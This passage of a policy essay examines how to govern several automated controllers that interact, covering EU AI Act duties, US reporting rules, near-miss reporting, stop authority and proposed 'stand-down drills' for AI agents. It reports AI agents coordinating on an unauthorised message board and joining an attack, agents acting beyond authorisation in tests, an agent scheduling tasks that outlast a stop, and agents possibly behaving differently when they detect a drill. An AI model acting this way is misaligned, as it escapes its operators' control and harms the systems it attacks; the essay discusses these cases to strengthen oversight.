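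Reassessment is probably the hardest of these to sustain. If ten controllers each receive one update a month and each update needs a week of joint testing, the operator faces 70 days of testing every month. Testing all ten updates together would cut this to one week, but if the test failed, engineers would have to find which one caused the failure. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests restricting when updates may happen, for example to when a car is parked and empty, and keeping the last working version ready. It adds that going back to it is not always right, because the new version may have fixed a serious flaw.

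Logs from different controllers need timestamps from a shared clock. If the timestamps in two logs are out of step by two seconds, investigators can't tell which of two commands came first when the commands were one second apart. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew began to descend in the same second that TCAS commanded them to climb.

A safe state can be hard to define. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives the example of a self-driving car, which is not safe if it stops on a level crossing. A system can also do harm on its way to a safe state. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as it normally did after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Testing whether the car was safe once parked at the kerb would not have revealed this danger.

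### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the text after this year's amendment in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An organisation that runs several controllers is normally the deployer of each. The Act uses "operator" for every company in the supply chain.

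Some AI systems are high-risk because of their use, for example as safety components in electricity supply. Others are high-risk because they are products that need outside safety approval, such as medical devices or lifts, or because they protect such products.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Does it cover interactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Only indirectly |
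| Human oversight (Article 14) | The provider makes it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | No, single systems only |
| Robustness (Article 15) | The provider makes the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies | Yes, including those that arise from other systems |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent supervisors, monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | No, single systems only |
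| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses data on performance | Yes, with other AI systems "where relevant" |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | Not specifically |

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the first four duties in the table. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards appear.

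The amendment does not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. But both concern high-risk systems, and the amendment does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Monitoring and incident reporting therefore seem unlikely to have much practical effect before the later dates.

Many older systems may stay outside the Act. It applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If an operator placed a new controller beside an old one, only the new one would have to meet the requirements.

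Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, cars or machinery. Under the amendment, aviation rule-makers must take the Act's technical requirements into account. For machinery, the European Commission must write separate requirements that also reflect the duties on monitoring and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Where conflicts escape the Act

The conflict between the heater and the cooler isn't "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under the Act, because both are being used as intended. The Act's definition mentions interaction with other systems, including AI systems, but only where a system is used against its intended purpose. A provider must still consider foreseeable risks in normal use, so a heater supplier that knows its product will share a cabin with a cooler must consider the risk of conflict. Article 9 limits this duty to risks that the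 provider can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information.

Some conflicts need arbitration that only the deployer can install, yet the Act does not require deployers to analyse the safety of their controllers as a group. It requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, but exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

Contracts leave a similar gap. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers that covers information and technical access. Two companies that sell separate controllers to the same operator need no agreement with each other. If the operator combined both controllers into a single system and put it into service under its own name, it would probably count as the provider of that system. The operator would then be legally responsible for the combination, but this also gives operators a reason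 to keep the systems formally separate.

The definition of a safety component can leave out a dangerous controller. A component counts if its purpose is to protect people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Under the amendment, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. A literal reading would therefore exclude an energy-saving controller that is harmless when it fails and dangerous only when it works as designed alongside another controller.

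### Reporting deadlines

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
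|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

A large blackout would not obviously fall under the two-day limit. Spain and Portugal had their power back within 16 hours, so one could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible.

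A provider has to report an incident once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Conflicts between controllers can make that link hard to find. The heater's and cooler's suppliers may each look at their own log, see a controller that worked correctly, and conclude that the cause lay elsewhere. The Act covers any "incident or malfunctioning", so correct operation does not remove the duty to report, but each supplier may lack the records that would reveal the link. The deployer has both sets of records and must inform the provider and the authorities immediately when it identifies a serious incident, so it is best placed to report that two systems were involved.

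### US rules for automated vehicles and medical devices

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, avoids this difficulty by not asking for a cause. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Under the June 2025 version of its order, companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. The duty applies if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

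A company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its software worked correctly, so the rule is well suited to detecting conflicts. But the order covers single vehicles and does not specifically address conflicts between controllers. If two automated cars collided, each company would report on its own car. The reports also depend on the companies' honesty. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports on the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

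Some medical devices measure something like blood pressure or blood sugar and adjust a treatment automatically, forming a control loop through the patient's body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on these devices in 2023, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends that manufacturers analyse hazards, allow for differences between patients and design a fallback mode for when automatic control fails.

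Several devices on one patient can conflict even if no cable connects them. For example, if one pump gives too much of a sedative, which lowers blood pressure, another compensates with more of a drug that raises it. The blood pressure on the monitor stays on target, as the temperature did in the crew module, while both doses rise. The maker of either pump treats the other as a disturbance its device must withstand. The FDA's guidance is for manufacturers seeking approval for a particular device, so it mainly concerns single systems and makes no one responsible for the set of devices that a hospital connects to a patient. The hospital would have to decide which pumps may run automatically at the same time, and to display their doses together.

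### Voluntary guidance for industry

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies advise operators to understand how AI can fail, decide whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also advise against letting language models make a plant's safety decisions.

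This advice would prevent some conflicts, because an unnecessary controller that is never added can't conflict with the others. But the principles mostly cover how an AI system fits into an existing plant, and they include no method for handling two AI controllers with different objectives. An operator could follow all of them for each controller and still have the crew module's problem.

The Safety Critical Systems Club addresses interactions more directly. Three of its objectives concern "interacting items", meaning outside systems with which a vehicle or other platform is expected to interact:

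- The developer identifies the items that could affect safety and understands their effects.
- The platform stays safe when these items behave as intended.
- It also stays safe when they are missing or give misleading information.

The second objective applies to the conflicts described here because they can occur without any failure. The Club points out that the objective also covers vehicles from the same manufacturer, which may run different software versions or have learned different behaviour. Testing every combination is impossible, so developers have to justify which ones they test.

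Systems from other manufacturers are harder to test, because companies may not want to reveal how their products behave. The Club describes two ways to deal with this. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and simulate the products together, though it might lack the staff or the will. Alternatively, each manufacturer could treat the others' systems as essentially unpredictable and test whether its own can cope with them. The second approach protects secrets but may lead to cautious designs, for example a car that leaves room for every move another car might make.

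The Club admits that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use". It also leaves out most organisational questions, such as staff competence, so its objectives cover what a developer should show but not who in the operator's organisation should be responsible for the combined controllers.

### Independent investigation

After a conflict causes harm, an investigator independent of the suppliers can obtain all the records and examine how the controllers interacted. Aviation treaties require accident investigations to aim at prevention rather than blame, which makes people more willing to talk. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined both Uber's software and Volvo's inactive braking system, so it could describe how they were incompatible.

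AI companies have begun to publish accounts of their own incidents. *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Public Digital, praises the UK AI Security Institute for publishing a detailed technical report after agents behaved in unauthorised ways during its cybersecurity tests. It also credits Anthropic and OpenAI for similar disclosures. Such reports let others learn from an incident, but the organisation still chooses what to look for and what to publish.

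METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems, helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. About 700 of them then joined the attack. Investigators who examined the agents one at a time could have missed the message board's role.

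### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought the air traffic controller's clearance meant they could safely descend, while controllers believed pilots were responsible for staying clear of the ground. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

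In 1976 the US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. NASA runs it, so pilots and air traffic controllers don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

A similar system would suit operators with several controllers because a near miss reveals a conflict before anyone is hurt. The EU's duty to report serious incidents starts only once harm has occurred. The Safety Critical Systems Club recommends reviewing near misses, but only within one developer's fleet. As with United and TWA, the operator that needs the warning may be another company using the same pair of products.

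Organisations also have to act on reports quickly. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's mistaken instruction instead of the one from TCAS, and about 100 people were injured. Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the same kind of conflict led to the Überlingen collision. Voluntary reports can't replace measurement, because if reports of conflicts double, there may be twice as many conflicts, or staff may have become more willing to report them.

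### Authority to stop

While Piper Alpha was burning, two neighbouring platforms continued normal production, pumping oil into the pipelines that connected them to it and feeding the fire. Their managers could see or hear that something was badly wrong but were reluctant to shut down production without approval from the company on shore. The public inquiry led by Lord Cullen criticised the delay.

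The people closest to a conflict therefore need authority to stop a controller without first establishing fault. The operator must also protect them from punishment for false alarms, or they will hesitate next time. The owner of the combination should decide whether to restart the controller, because the person who stopped it may not know what the others are doing.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This works for one system, but a person with several stop buttons also needs to know which to press first. The order makes a large difference in the crew module after step 100, when both outputs are at 10.

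| What the crew stop | Cabin temperature immediately afterwards |
|---|---|
| Both machines together | 20.5 °C |
| The cooler only | 30.5 °C |
| The heater only | 10.5 °C |

At the start, when both outputs are zero, all three actions leave the cabin at 20.5 °C, so a test on the day of installation would suggest that the order doesn't matter.

### Drills that test whether agents stop

An opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill" for AI agents. The organisation running the agents orders them to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. The article argues that the agents must be working as a team during the drill and should have no access to real systems until they pass it. It reports no trials, but experience with groups of agents supports the idea.

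An order to the language model alone is not enough, because the model acts through software called a harness, which connects it to files, accounts and tools. Staff must be able to cut off access in the harness even if the model ignores the order. The agents must also have no rights to change the harness. A thorough drill could proceed as follows:

1. Staff give the agents a joint task in a copy of the real system, with their usual channels for messages.
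2. They order a stop without warning while the agents are busy and some commands are only half finished.
3. They withdraw the agents' access and record when the last action takes place.
4. They search for anything the agents left running, such as scheduled tasks, programs or work handed to other agents.
5. They check that the equipment has reached a safe state and can stay there.
6. They repeat the drill with one agent out of contact.

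The fourth step matters because tasks that agents schedule can keep running after the agents appear to have stopped. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent scheduled a task to check for messages indefinitely, and such a task could restart the exchange.

Testing agents one at a time overstates how reliably the whole group will stop. If each of 100 agents stops 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them stop in only about 37 percent of drills. With 1,200 agents that each stop 99.9 percent of the time, the figure is about 30 percent. Agents based on the same model will probably not fail independently, so a drill might end with nearly all of them stopped or with a large group still running.

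A few successful drills, like hours without an accident, prove little about rare failures. Agents may also recognise a drill and behave differently. An operator should therefore use drills to find faults and rely on access controls that work whether or not the agents cooperate.

### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems are dangerous to switch off. A hospital can't switch off a ventilator unless the patient has another way to breathe, and a grid company that shuts down its voltage control may cause a blackout. The AI Act nevertheless requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed presents a risk. To comply safely when people depend on the system, deployers need a fallback ready before they suspend it.

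The fallback might be manual control, a simpler automatic controller or a reduced service, and each has a limit. Two people might run a pumping station by hand for an hour but not for a week, and they lose the skill if they never practise. The safety case should state how long the fallback can last and what happens after that.

Drills can be dangerous too. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 during a test of backup power, for which staff had switched off some of the reactor's protections. An operator can reduce the risk by starting in simulation, then testing one small part of the real system while keeping every protection unrelated to the drill active. It should also decide in advance when to abandon the drill.

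### Evidence that the measures work

The best evidence is about outside inspection in general. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs, and because they were chosen at random, the inspections probably caused the difference. The study covered ordinary workplace injuries, so it doesn't show that a safety case for several controllers would have a similar effect.

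The evidence for safety cases is weaker. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the rules changed, but such disasters were already rare, and companies changed their equipment and training in the same period. No trial has compared operators that assess their controllers jointly with operators that assess them one by one. The argument for joint assessment rests on accidents in which separate assessments left out a link that contributed to the accident.

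One of these accidents happened despite a safety case. In September 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot air duct, so the danger came from an interaction between the fuel and hot-air systems. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had left many hazards unresolved and missed the significance of this one. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had treated the case as paperwork.

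Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An operator can counter this by paying an independent reviewer to argue that the system is unsafe, for example by finding a sequence of permitted commands that injures someone. The owner would learn more from any scenarios left unanswered than from another signature on the safety case.

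### Cost and commercial secrecy

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At that rate, compliance for five controllers would cost about €119,000 to €202,000. Because the estimate is per system, it may not include analysing the ten possible pairs of controllers.

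Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly gives more time instead of fixing this. An extra duty to assess combinations would add to the burden, but one joint analysis by the operator could replace some work that suppliers would otherwise duplicate, since each has to guess what other equipment its product will be used with. A small operator with two simple controllers could keep the analysis to a few pages, but a grid company would need a longer one.

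Secrecy is harder to overcome. Companies that report crashes to NHTSA have been able to ask it to withhold the software version and the description of what happened, which are among the details an outsider would need to recognise a conflict. Operators have more leverage than the public because they can refuse to buy a product. To check for most conflicts, they need to know which settings the controller can change, what quantities it is designed to control, how quickly it acts and what it does when it loses contact, but they don't need the supplier's source code or training data. For the crew module, the suppliers would only have had to disclose two targets and the rule for changing each output.
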